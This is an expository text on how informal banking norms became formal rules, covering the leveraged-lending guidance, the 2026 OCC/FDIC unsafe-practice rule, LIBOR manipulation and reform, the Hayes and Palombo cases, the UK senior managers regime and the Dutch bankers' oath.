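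The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025. In their joint statement (OCC, 2025), they said it was overly restrictive and had caused a significant drop in banks' market share and significant growth in nonbanks' share. They also objected that it covered some loans to financially strong companies, and cited the finding that it should have been submitted to Congress. White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* notes that the Federal Reserve had not yet rescinded it.

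Kim and colleagues' findings support the direction of the claim about market share, but not necessarily its size. The agencies gave no figures, and nonbanks may have grown over the twelve years for other reasons, including the higher capital requirements that banks faced after 2008.

Eight general principles replaced the guidance and its numerical thresholds. A bank should still define leveraged loans consistently, check that borrowers can reduce their debt over a reasonable period, and track its indirect exposure. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a bulletin to banks, confirms that examiners will continue to review underwriting, loan ratings and reserves against losses. The norm therefore remains in more general terms, and examiners still decide what counts as reasonable.

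### Writing rules for the supervisors

On 30 October 2025, the same two agencies had already proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice" by regulation. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it takes effect on 2 November. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) describes it as the first binding regulatory definition of the term. The rule mainly restricts the agencies, so juridification here applies to those who had enforced the informal norm.

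Since 1966, some courts had relied on a definition by John Horne, a regulator of savings institutions. He defined an unsafe practice as one contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new rule keeps the prudence test but requires more evidence of harm. The table is based on the agencies' explanation in the Federal Register (2026).

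| Finding | What examiners must establish | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | The agency can take enforcement action |
| MRA | Imprudent conduct that has done such harm or could reasonably be expected to create such harm or risk in foreseeable conditions, or a violation of banking law | The bank must take corrective action |
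| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not meet the standard for an MRA | The bank may ignore it |

Examiners can't require a plan in response to a supervisory observation, track whether the bank acts on the observation, or turn it into a matter requiring attention (MRA) just because the bank keeps ignoring it. But they can use the underlying facts when they rate the bank, so a banker who ignores an observation still takes a risk.

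Under these standards, an examiner who objected to a bank's loans at seven times EBITDA would have to show that they were imprudent and could be expected to do material harm. One bad loan would rarely be material to a large bank. The OCC had failed to meet a similar burden in the Bellaire case. Congress then removed that burden for capital, but the new rule imposes a comparable one for other risks.

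The agencies narrowed their proposal so that the final definition covers only institutions. The proposal would have applied the same definition to individual bankers, but one person's misconduct seldom threatens a large bank. A banker could have made reckless loans at a large bank without penalty, then moved to a small one and done the same.

### Formality or discretion

Supporters of the rule want protection from supervisors who make policy in private. One commenter argued that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into confidential dealings with individual banks. Banks also spend money answering criticisms that may have little to do with their safety. The OCC expects that issuing fewer MRAs will save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year. The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time with the rule, according to Jones Day's *Final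 OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026).

Opponents replied that supervisors need to act before harm is likely. They argued that the 2008 crisis showed regulations can't keep up with changes in banks' products, and that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies rejected this last claim as inconsistent with their experience. They conceded that a narrower standard could delay supervisors in discovering risks, and in extreme cases contribute to a bank's failure, but thought this unlikely.

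Both sides cited Silicon Valley Bank or other banks that failed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had underlying financial weaknesses and failed after customers withdrew large uninsured deposits. The agencies argue that their new standard would have allowed an MRA in 2022, because a considerable rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. That is easier to argue in hindsight, since an examiner early that year would have had to defend the forecast to a bank that might have disagreed.

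The rule also leaves more to judgement than its supporters might have liked. The agencies declined to quantify "likely" or "material", or to list the generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and they reserved the right to treat a widespread practice as imprudent. Examiners must base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning". A bank can cite that requirement in an appeal, but it doesn't settle what counts as prudent. The Federal Reserve adopted comparable limits on its examiners through guidance, so those limits are themselves soft law.

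The leveraged-lending episode weakens the common argument that informal norms work faster than binding rules. The regulators asked for comments in March 2012 and issued the guidance a year later, but large banks responded only after November 2014. The regulators probably had time to make a binding rule, which banks could have challenged in court and Congress could have reviewed. Discretion is easier to defend when a danger is specific to one bank and growing quickly, because a general rule would come too late.

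## LIBOR: an honesty norm becomes a criminal offence

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a set of interest rates, published every business day, that estimated what large banks would pay to borrow from each other without collateral. A lender could charge a company, say, six-month LIBOR plus 2 per cent, and traders used LIBOR to settle most interest-rate derivatives. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it.

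LIBOR was based on banks' estimates of the interest they would pay on loans they had usually not taken out. There was therefore usually no loan file to check, as there is when an American examiner doubts a leveraged loan. Until April 2013, no regulator had the specific job of overseeing these estimates.

### Sixteen answers to a hypothetical question

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association, ran LIBOR. It chose a panel of banks for each currency, with 16 banks for major currencies such as the dollar. Each morning a submitter at every bank stated the rate at which the bank could borrow, for a range of loan periods, if it asked for and then accepted offers from other banks "in reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. For each period, the data company Thomson Reuters dropped the highest four and lowest four of the 16 rates and published the average of the other eight.

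The question rarely had one correct answer. In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on two convicted traders, Lord Leggatt explains that submitters normally had no actual offer to report. A submitter had to estimate the rate from recent loans, prices in related markets and what brokers told her. She might honestly conclude only that it was between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent, but the BBA required a single figure.

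The informal norm was that this figure would be the bank's real opinion. The BBA published every bank's submission each day, which was supposed to uphold the norm. A BBA committee could also investigate submissions and act against a bank. But the panel banks helped run this oversight, the committee's membership was not public, and the BBA lobbied for the same banks. Nobody routinely compared submissions with actual trades, and banks didn't have to keep records of the trades they relied on. In the compliance inequality, the expected penalty *p* × *F* was close to zero, and the social cost *s* was low because outsiders could rarely tell that a submission was dishonest.

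### What an altered submission was worth

Dropping the extremes protected LIBOR less than one might expect. In the invented example below, 16 banks submit dollar rates for a one-month loan. Then one bank, and later a second, submits 4.35 per cent instead of its honest rate of 4.28. The last column shows how much a trader who will receive one month's interest at LIBOR on $15 billion gains from the false submissions.

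| | Lowest four, dropped | Middle eight | Highest four, dropped | LIBOR | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4.26, 4.27, 4.27, 4.28 | 4.28 twice, 4.29 four times, 4.30 twice | 4.30, 4.31, 4.31, 4.32 | 4.29000% | $0 |
| One bank submits 4.35 | 4.26, 4.27, 4.27, 4.28 | 4.28 once, 4.29 four times, 4.30 three times | 4.31, 4.31, 4.32, 4.35 | 4.29250% | $31,250 |
| Two banks submit 4.35 | 4.26, 4.27, 4.27, 4.28 | 4.29 four times, 4.30 three times, 4.31 once | 4.31, 4.32, 4.35, 4.35 | 4.29625% | $78,125 |

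The bank's false 4.35 is left out of the calculation, but it moves the bank to the top of the ranking, so another bank's 4.30 replaces the bank's true 4.28 in the middle eight. Two banks acting together gain two and a half times as much as one.

Leggatt describes a real case with a smaller effect. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the bank's dollar submitter in London. His traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion, and he wanted the rate to be higher. The submitter had expected to submit 4.29 per cent but submitted 4.295. The other seven submissions in the middle eight were all 4.29, so LIBOR rose from 4.29 to 4.29063 per cent. By the same arithmetic, this was worth about $7,800 to Deutsche Bank, at the expense of the parties on the other side of its trades.

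That is very little for a bank, but the request took one email, and traders could send another whenever their positions changed. Neither man had much reason to expect a penalty. When detection is this unlikely, only conscience, the moral cost *m*, keeps someone from cheating for even a small gain.

### Two reasons to misreport

Traders' requests caused one of the two main kinds of misreporting. Outsiders could not detect it from the submissions, because a bank might profit from a higher rate one day and a lower one the next, depending on its positions. Some traders also asked for help from brokers, whose market information submitters at other banks relied on.

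The other kind, known as lowballing, became common during the financial crisis. Each bank's submission was published daily, which was meant to keep banks honest, but a bank that reported higher borrowing costs than its rivals looked as if it was in trouble. Some banks therefore submitted rates below what they thought they would have to pay.

The Wheatley Review summarises the findings on Barclays by the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator. Barclays' submitters took account of requests from its derivatives traders when making LIBOR submissions. They also lowered their submissions on managers' instructions, after senior management became worried about bad press. Staff raised concerns about LIBOR with the compliance department three times, and each time the department failed to deal with them properly. Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009.

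Adherence to the honesty norm had clearly weakened by the time Parliament acted, but it is hard to say when this happened. The American case against Barclays covered conduct from 2005, the year of Connolly's email. Investigators found this conduct by reading messages, and there is no comparable record of how submitters behaved in LIBOR's early years.

Regulators in Britain and the United States began looking into the allegations around 2008. At that stage they had more reason to suspect lowballing than trading requests, since some commentators were already treating Barclays' submissions as a sign that it was struggling to raise money. The FSA began investigating in 2009, but its powers were limited. Submitting to LIBOR was not a "regulated activity", so submitters did not need the FSA's approval, and the law on market abuse was designed for trading in particular instruments.

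In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early. The FSA relied on general principles, including one that a firm "must observe proper standards of market conduct", and on the connection between LIBOR and activities it did regulate. Such open wording had lost favour after Northern Rock, but it let the FSA punish conduct that no specific rule covered. American authorities separately fined Barclays $360 million. Barclays was the first bank to settle, and investigations of others continued.

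### Writing the norm down

After the Barclays findings, the government asked Wheatley, a managing director of the FSA, to review LIBOR. He published a discussion paper in August 2012 and his final report seven weeks later. HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published* quotes a minister saying that LIBOR's self-regulation "has failed". HM Treasury later announced that the government had accepted all of Wheatley's recommendations.

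Wheatley decided against replacing LIBOR because a quick switch would have put too many existing contracts at risk. He wanted the industry to keep control of what LIBOR measured, and public authorities to enforce honest answers from the banks. The new regime therefore combined several kinds of written rules.

| Text | Who wrote it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence, section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012 | Parliament | Nobody may knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement intended for use in setting a benchmark |
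| Regulated activity | Government and the regulator | Banks that submit, and the organisation that runs LIBOR, need authorisation and adequate controls |
| Approval of individuals | The regulator | The manager in charge of submissions must be fit for the role and can be fined or banned |
| Code of conduct | LIBOR's new administrator, with the industry | Detailed procedures, records and audits |

Section 91, as Leggatt quotes it, does not require prosecutors to show that anyone hoped to make money. It can therefore cover a banker who submits a low rate to protect the bank's reputation as well as a trader who wants a profit.

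Many respondents to Wheatley's discussion paper were wary of criminal penalties, some because submitters would still have to use their judgement. At least one argued that the offence could backfire if prosecution proved difficult, because the authorities would face criticism for not using it. Wheatley thought that fines might not deter everyone, given the sums involved, and that people who manipulated LIBOR probably knew they were being dishonest.

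The code was meant to reduce the need for judgement. In his interim guidelines, Wheatley told submitters to rely first on their own bank's borrowing, then on transactions they had observed between others, then on quotes, and to use expert judgement only if they had no relevant transactions. He wanted banks to keep records of their trades, seat submitters away from derivatives traders and bring in outside auditors. He also recommended waiting at least three months before publishing individual submissions, which would weaken the motive for submitting falsely low rates.

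A private company, ICE Benchmark Administration, took over LIBOR from the BBA. Wheatley had suggested cutting the number of published rates from 150 to as few as 20, because few banks traded in many of the currencies and periods. By 2017 there were 35, for five currencies and seven periods, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Future of LIBOR*.

The European Benchmark Regulation also let authorities compel banks to contribute to a critical benchmark for a limited time, and required some firms to plan what they would do if a benchmark they used ended. Wheatley had already recommended a similar power to compel banks in Britain in 2012, in case they left the panels.

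### Banks that wanted to leave

Banks did become reluctant to take part. In his July 2017 speech *The future of LIBOR*, Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said he and his colleagues had spent "a lot of time persuading panel banks to continue". The FCA had regulated LIBOR since April 2013. Bailey feared that if one bank left, others would follow, and contracts all over the world would lose the rate they depended on.

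Twenty banks had agreed to keep submitting for the time being, although many wanted to stop as soon as they could. Banks on the panel had to pay for controls and audits, and they risked having an investigator later question their judgement. They could leave the panel and still use LIBOR in their own contracts.

Most of the rules in earlier sections applied to business that banks wanted to do. A bank that dislikes its capital requirement still has to meet it if it wants to lend. But submitting rates for LIBOR was voluntary and brought a bank little direct profit, so the simplest way to avoid a penalty for a bad submission was not to submit. The inequality compares only obeying with disobeying, so it leaves out this third choice.

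Bailey therefore proposed an end date. The FCA would ask the banks to keep submitting voluntarily until the end of 2021, and after that it would neither persuade nor compel them to. European law did not allow him to force a bank to stay that long, but most of the people he had consulted thought users needed four or five years to switch. He also thought users would not prepare seriously without a date. In Switzerland, serious work on replacing another failing benchmark had begun only after the authorities set an end date for it.

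Mondaq's *Time to abandon hope* reports that regulators soon told users to treat the end of LIBOR as "a certainty". LIBOR was out of use by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

### Did the law or the market end LIBOR?

Bailey blamed the market and said he did not suspect further wrongdoing. For one combination of currency and loan period, about a dozen banks submitted a rate every business day of 2016, but together they made only fifteen loans or deposits of a suitable size that year.

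Unsecured lending between banks was already shrinking before the new LIBOR rules, for reasons unrelated to the penalties for false submissions. Wheatley found very little trading in many currencies and loan lengths in 2011. Banks had become more afraid to lend to each other without collateral after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. New liquidity rules also encouraged them to borrow for longer or against collateral, and central banks supplied plenty of cash.

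But a lack of trading had not ended LIBOR before. The market was often illiquid between 2007 and 2009, yet banks kept submitting estimates every day, and a wrong estimate was unlikely to have consequences for them. Trades mattered much more as evidence once the rules required banks to justify their submissions and penalised dishonesty. If trading had been plentiful, banks could have defended most of their submissions with records, and the same rules would probably have worried them less.

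The most plausible explanation combines the two. The shrinking market left banks without evidence for their opinions, and the reforms made it risky to give opinions without evidence. Comparing panels in busy and quiet currencies might show which mattered more, because the same penalties applied to both.

It is also unclear how far the rules restored honesty while LIBOR lasted. Submissions were probably more honest after 2013. Bailey praised a "step change" in how banks controlled them, and better records would have made a request like Connolly's riskier. However, the absence of a new scandal is weak evidence of honesty, because the old one had also gone unnoticed for years.

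### Measuring instead of asking

The replacements for LIBOR are based on actual transactions, not on anyone's opinion. In Britain a working group chose SONIA, an average of the interest paid on overnight sterling loans. Its American counterpart chose a rate for loans secured on Treasury securities. In both countries the central bank collects the data from all the relevant firms, so the rates don't rely on a panel of banks volunteering to contribute.

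A trader can still try to influence a transaction-based rate by dealing at an artificial price, a possibility Wheatley raised in 2012. Two safeguards limit this even if nobody involved is honest. The trader has to find someone to trade with and may lose money on the deal, whereas a false LIBOR submission cost nothing. The market is also much larger than a panel of 16, so one trade has less effect than one submission did.

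The new overnight rates also include very little of two premiums that were part of six-month LIBOR, one for lending to a bank for six months and one for the risk that the bank might fail. Bailey thought most users would not miss these premiums. Many traders used LIBOR derivatives only to bet on or hedge against changes in the general level of interest rates. A company with a LIBOR loan gained nothing from paying more when banks looked less safe. A bank might want its loan income to rise with its own borrowing costs, but banks were no longer raising much money in the market that LIBOR was meant to measure.

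Existing contracts were harder to switch, since the parties had agreed to pay LIBOR and an overnight rate would usually be lower. One option Bailey discussed was to calculate the difference once and add it to the overnight rate as a fixed amount. The total would still move with the market, but nobody would have to estimate each morning what a bank would pay to borrow.

### The convictions of Hayes and Palombo

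The traders whose conduct prompted the new criminal offence had acted before it existed, so the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged them with conspiracy to defraud instead. This is an old judge-made offence that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had called an "indefensible anomaly". Between 2013 and 2019 the SFO prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR. Seven were convicted at trial, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted.

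Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. He admitted he had asked submitters for high or low rates to suit his positions. In his defence, he said he wanted them to choose from the range of rates at which the bank might really borrow. If a submitter was hesitating between 1.23 and 1.24 per cent, he might ask for 1.23, but he claimed he had not asked anyone to submit a rate they did not believe in.

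At Tom Hayes's trial in 2015, the judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission was not genuine if the submitter had taken any account of a trading advantage, even if she would have submitted the same figure anyway. The jury convicted Hayes, and he was sentenced to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years in 2019 over EURIBOR submissions.

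An American appeals court took almost the opposite view in 2022, when it reversed the convictions of Connolly and a colleague. It held that a submission was not false, whatever the motive, if the bank could have borrowed at that rate. Leggatt rejected this test for English law. A bank can always find someone to lend to it at more than the market rate, so under that test no inflated submission would ever be false. In English law, a person who submits a rate represents it as her opinion, so she lies if she does not hold that opinion.

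The three approaches lead to different results in two invented cases. In both, a trader has asked for a low rate, the submitter enters 1.23 per cent, and the bank could have borrowed at that rate.

| | She thought 1.23 and 1.24 equally likely | She thought the rate was 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes's trial judge | Not genuine, as a matter of law | Not genuine, as a matter of law |
| American appeals court | Not false | Not false |
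| UK Supreme Court | The jury must decide whether 1.23 was a rate she genuinely believed in | False, if the jury finds that this was what she thought |

In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. Leggatt agreed with the trial judge that the BBA's definition did not allow banks to consider their own commercial advantage, but the judge had wrongly treated a departure from the definition as proof of a lie. A jury might well infer from the trader's request that the submitter did not believe her own figure, but the judge could not require it to do so.

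Leggatt's reasoning also addresses when an industry text becomes law. Judges interpret statutes and contracts because courts have to decide what rights and duties they create. The Court of Appeal had earlier let a judge interpret the City's takeover code, which is not a statute but has a panel with public powers to enforce it. In Hayes's case, the SFO had expressly declined to argue that the BBA's definition imposed legal duties. It accused him only of breaking the ordinary duty not to deceive people for gain. That charge depended on what he and the submitters believed, which is a question of fact for a jury whatever the text's legal status.

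The court did not find that the two men had been honest. The UK Supreme Court's official summary, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), notes "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. IFR, a financial magazine, reports that Hayes at first admitted acting dishonestly when the SFO interviewed him in 2013. But he was then cooperating under an agreement that helped him avoid extradition to the United States, and he later withdrew from it and pleaded not guilty.

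The SFO decided not to seek a retrial. Hayes had already served five and a half years, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) reports that five more convictions may be unsafe.

Legislators and regulators can still explicitly forbid submitters to consider a trading position at all, as the trial judge did by interpretation. A regulator can then penalise a breach without proving that anyone lied. Wheatley's code was meant to list what a submitter must disregard. The criminal offence of 2012, however, still requires a false or misleading statement. If a submitter chose the more profitable of two rates that she thought equally likely, a jury would presumably have to decide whether she had given her honest opinion.

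## Personal responsibility in banks: the British senior managers regime and the Dutch oath

The LIBOR investigations led to fines for banks and prosecutions of traders and brokers, but few formal penalties for the executives who ran the banks. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of British MPs and peers, concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures that happened while they were in charge by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It argued that nobody is held accountable unless responsibility rests with an individual.

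The idea that a banker should answer for what happens under him is much older than the Commission. But by 2008 large banks made many decisions in committees, so it was often unclear whom a supervisor should blame. Regulators approved individuals under the earlier Approved Persons Regime, but critics thought it made regulators vet too many people and distracted them from the key decision-makers.

### Putting a name to each risk

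The Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced that system at British banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) runs it jointly with the FCA. The table is based on the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

| Part of the regime | Whom it covers | What it requires |
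|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Chief executives, finance heads and other top decision-makers, including the chairs of boards and some committees | A regulator approves them, and each has a written statement of responsibilities |
| Certification | Other staff who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers | The firm checks that they are "fit and proper" on appointment and every year after that |
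| Regulatory references | People moving into either kind of role | Former employers report on their conduct over the previous six years |
| Conduct rules | Almost all staff | Integrity, skill and care, and openness with regulators, with extra rules for senior managers |

Some responsibilities come with a post. The head of operations, for example, answers for the bank's technology. A bank must divide other responsibilities among its senior managers, including those for its culture and its treatment of whistleblowers. It also draws up a map of who manages what. If something goes wrong, a supervisor can use these records to find the person responsible.

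That person is guilty only if she failed to take "reasonable steps" to control her part of the business and to supervise anyone to whom she delegated it. The original legislation would have required her to prove that she had taken them. Parliament dropped that reversed burden of proof in 2016, so the regulator has to show that her steps were inadequate.

Shareholders pay a bank's fines, but under the regime the manager responsible could lose her bonus or her career. Even a modest fine can matter to her. But the "reasonable steps" test also gives her a reason to keep records, such as a weekly risk report she can show an investigator even if she never read it.

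### What the 2020 evaluation measured

The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers for its evaluation. Among those who replied, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms thought the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour in the industry. A bank has little to gain by telling its regulator that its managers behave no better than before, and the PRA acknowledged that regulated firms' answers are hard to interpret.

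Critics also questioned the survey's size. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms that answered were less than 10 per cent of those the PRA regulated. This objection is weaker, because 120 candid answers from a balanced sample would be quite informative, and asking all 1,500 firms would not have made any of them more candid.

The evaluation also cites an independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body. The share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is better evidence of adherence, because the employees watch senior managers at work and do not have to defend the regime. But the population surveyed grew over those years, and the survey had no comparison group of employees whose bosses were outside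 the regime.

Records of what firms did are harder to reconcile with such a large improvement. A firm must notify regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule, whether by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or a cut in pay. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 104 notifications about certified staff and 16 about senior managers, who held about 7,850 approved roles. Yet between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious incidents.

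The gap between the two counts suggests that firms may sometimes penalise a manager without recording a breach, although the counts cover different years and a manager can lose part of a bonus over a bad result without having broken a conduct rule. Both sides have a reason to prefer this, because the employee avoids a damaging reference and the firm avoids telling its regulator that it employed someone unsuitable. The PRA pointed out that a firm must notify it regardless of any agreement with the employee.

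References had a similar problem. Some firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on file, and the PRA wondered whether references were sometimes unnecessarily punitive. If one remark can end a career, a manager who thinks a colleague made an honest mistake may prefer to write nothing, which makes the record less informative.

### Approvals without refusals

In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers and approved 1,146. Firms withdrew 98, and the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate.

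This need not mean that its checks were lax, because firms could withdraw an application before the PRA decided, and had good reason to if they sensed doubt. Supervisors may have discouraged some of the withdrawn candidates, much as the Governor of the Bank of England once discouraged doubtful plans. Others may have taken another job, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

Supervisors also used the new documents informally. After meetings with a bank, they increasingly asked it to name the senior manager who would deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, the PRA's head, told bankers in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". In an internal survey, about 70 per cent of supervisors thought the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, though they might be expected to like a tool that made their work easier. The regime had at least changed how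 supervisors and banks dealt with each other. Supervisors of a large bank could now learn from a written statement who was responsible for what, which the old Discount Office had known from personal acquaintance.

### Enforcement and the Staley cases

Formal penalties were rare. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reports that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime and brought one successful enforcement action. The PRA opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and its evaluation, but its completed cases mostly concerned breaches of the older standards. The low count is consistent with the regime deterring misconduct, but also with regulators being unable to prove it.

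The first prominent case involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior employee he had helped to recruit. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job.

The second case against Staley concerned a letter that Barclays sent to the FCA in 2019, which said he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA concluded that the letter was misleading and that Staley had recklessly approved it. It decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to such decisions, upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

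Both cases show that regulators could penalise the head of a large bank, as the Commission had wanted. But they concerned Staley's own actions, so investigators did not need a map of responsibilities to find the right person. The Approved Persons Regime had also required integrity and due care, so regulators could probably have brought similar cases under it.

A smaller case is a better test of what was new. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts for days or longer. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the supplier running the system. He had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million. The PRA went beyond checking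 the paperwork and asked whether Abarca should have relied on what the supplier told him. If regulators do that often enough, a report that a manager kept but never read will be a poor defence. But there have been so few cases that managers can't have learned much about which steps count as reasonable.

### Lightening the regime

By 2025 hardly anyone in the industry or government wanted to abolish the regime, but many wanted to make it cheaper. Firms that answered an earlier discussion paper generally agreed that the regime was meeting its objectives, according to the FCA (2025). The government and the regulators nonetheless set out to halve its burden on firms.

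Certification attracted the most complaints. Large firms had to repeat thousands of assessments every year. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. A small minority said that certification maintained a sense of personal responsibility below the top level, and that standards might diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms.

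The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) gives firms longer to arrange a replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. Previously, a stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, and regulators had to approve a replacement within that time. Now the firm only has to apply for approval within the 12 weeks. In return, the senior managers' conduct rules apply to the stand-in from the start. The PRA had also cut its median time for deciding on a senior manager from 62 days to 28 in a year.

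Larger changes need legislation, and HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that the necessary bill had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. On 22 October the regulators proposed how they would use it:

- They would abolish certification. The FCA would rely on firms' existing duties to employ suitable staff, and firms would check honesty and competence on appointment and whenever they had reason to, as the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. The PRA would still require reasonable steps to keep people without integrity out of the roles concerned.
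- Firms would appoint some senior managers, such as the head of internal audit, after their own checks and then notify the regulator. Chief executives, finance heads and chairs would still need approval. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA expects about 43 per cent fewer applications.
- Firms would keep their statements of responsibilities up to date internally but would no longer have to send in each revision.

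The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the proposed reforms would cut this by about 53 per cent, according to the law firm Katten in *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Ending certification would save £133 million, more than half of the total saving. The FCA has also suggested renaming the regime the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime", according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

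According to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026), the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk. How much more risk depends on whether certification ever changed who worked in banking. If firms renewed nearly everyone's certificate without much thought, they were mainly keeping records, and little adherence will be lost. If the yearly check led some managers to confront a problem they would otherwise have ignored, the loss could be real but very hard to detect, because firms would also stop keeping the records that might reveal it.

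The proposals would move many of the detailed duties from statute into the regulators' rulebooks. Regulators could then change these duties without asking Parliament, but the duties would still bind firms, so senior managers would not return to an informal norm.

### The Dutch oath

The Netherlands tried more directly to write standards for bankers' character. After the state rescued several large banks in 2008, the Dutch Banking Association wrote a Banking Code, which took effect in 2010. Banks had to follow it or explain why they had not. Their executives had to sign a declaration that they would act ethically, but nobody could discipline them for breaking it.

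The government then turned the declaration into law. From 2013 directors of financial firms had to take an oath, and on 1 April 2015 the government extended the requirement to everyone working at a bank in the Netherlands, roughly 90,000 people. They may swear before God or make a secular promise.

A banker swears to work with integrity and care, and to weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society against each other while putting the customer first. He promises to obey the law and the industry's codes, keep secrets, and not misuse what he knows. He also promises to be open about his conduct, to recognise his responsibility to society, and to try to maintain trust in the financial sector.

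Most of the oath is a list of informal norms that a conscientious banker would have accepted anyway. The new part was a disciplinary system, in which an independent foundation, Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, enforces a code of conduct tied to the oath. Anyone can report a bank employee to the foundation. Its director investigates and may offer a settlement or bring the case to a disciplinary committee, which can reprimand the employee, fine them up to €25,000 or ban them from working at banks for up to three years. Either side can appeal.

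Typical cases have involved employees who looked up the accounts of relatives or acquaintances without a business reason, or who forged a customer's signature. Some received temporary bans from the industry. These breaches of trust are very different from the decisions that endangered Dutch banks in 2008, and critics complain that the system mainly catches junior staff.

This is partly because some breaches are easier to prove than others. A bank's computers record who opened which account and when, so an investigator can quickly prove a breach. It is much harder to prove that an executive gave society's interests too little weight when he approved a product, because there is no such record and he can nearly always claim that he gave them enough. Enforcement therefore concentrates on the parts of the oath where breaches leave a record, and the number of rulings is a poor measure of how well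 bankers keep the rest.

The oath is also unlikely to have the effect of a freely given promise. Tyran and Feld's students could vote against a penalty, but a Dutch bank employee cannot refuse the oath and keep his job. His colleagues therefore learn nothing about his intentions when he takes it. The ceremony might still remind him of norms he already accepts.

### Bankers and coin tosses

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) studied such reminders in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. A winning toss could earn about $20. Before tossing, some employees answered questions about their work at the bank, while others answered questions on topics such as how much television they watched.

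Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports should average close to 50 per cent wins. Suppose people report every win honestly and turn a share *q* of their losses into wins. The reported share of wins is then

50% + *q* × 50%

The employees who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6 per cent wins, which implies that they misreported about 3 per cent of their losing tosses, though the result is also consistent with complete honesty. Those who had thought about their work reported 58.2 per cent wins, which implies that they misreported about 16 per cent of their losing tosses. Thinking about work did not have this effect on employees in other industries.

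Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking weakened honesty. The bankers were honest enough as private people, so the problem seemed to be what they associated with their job. The researchers thought a professional oath, supported by training, might help change these associations.

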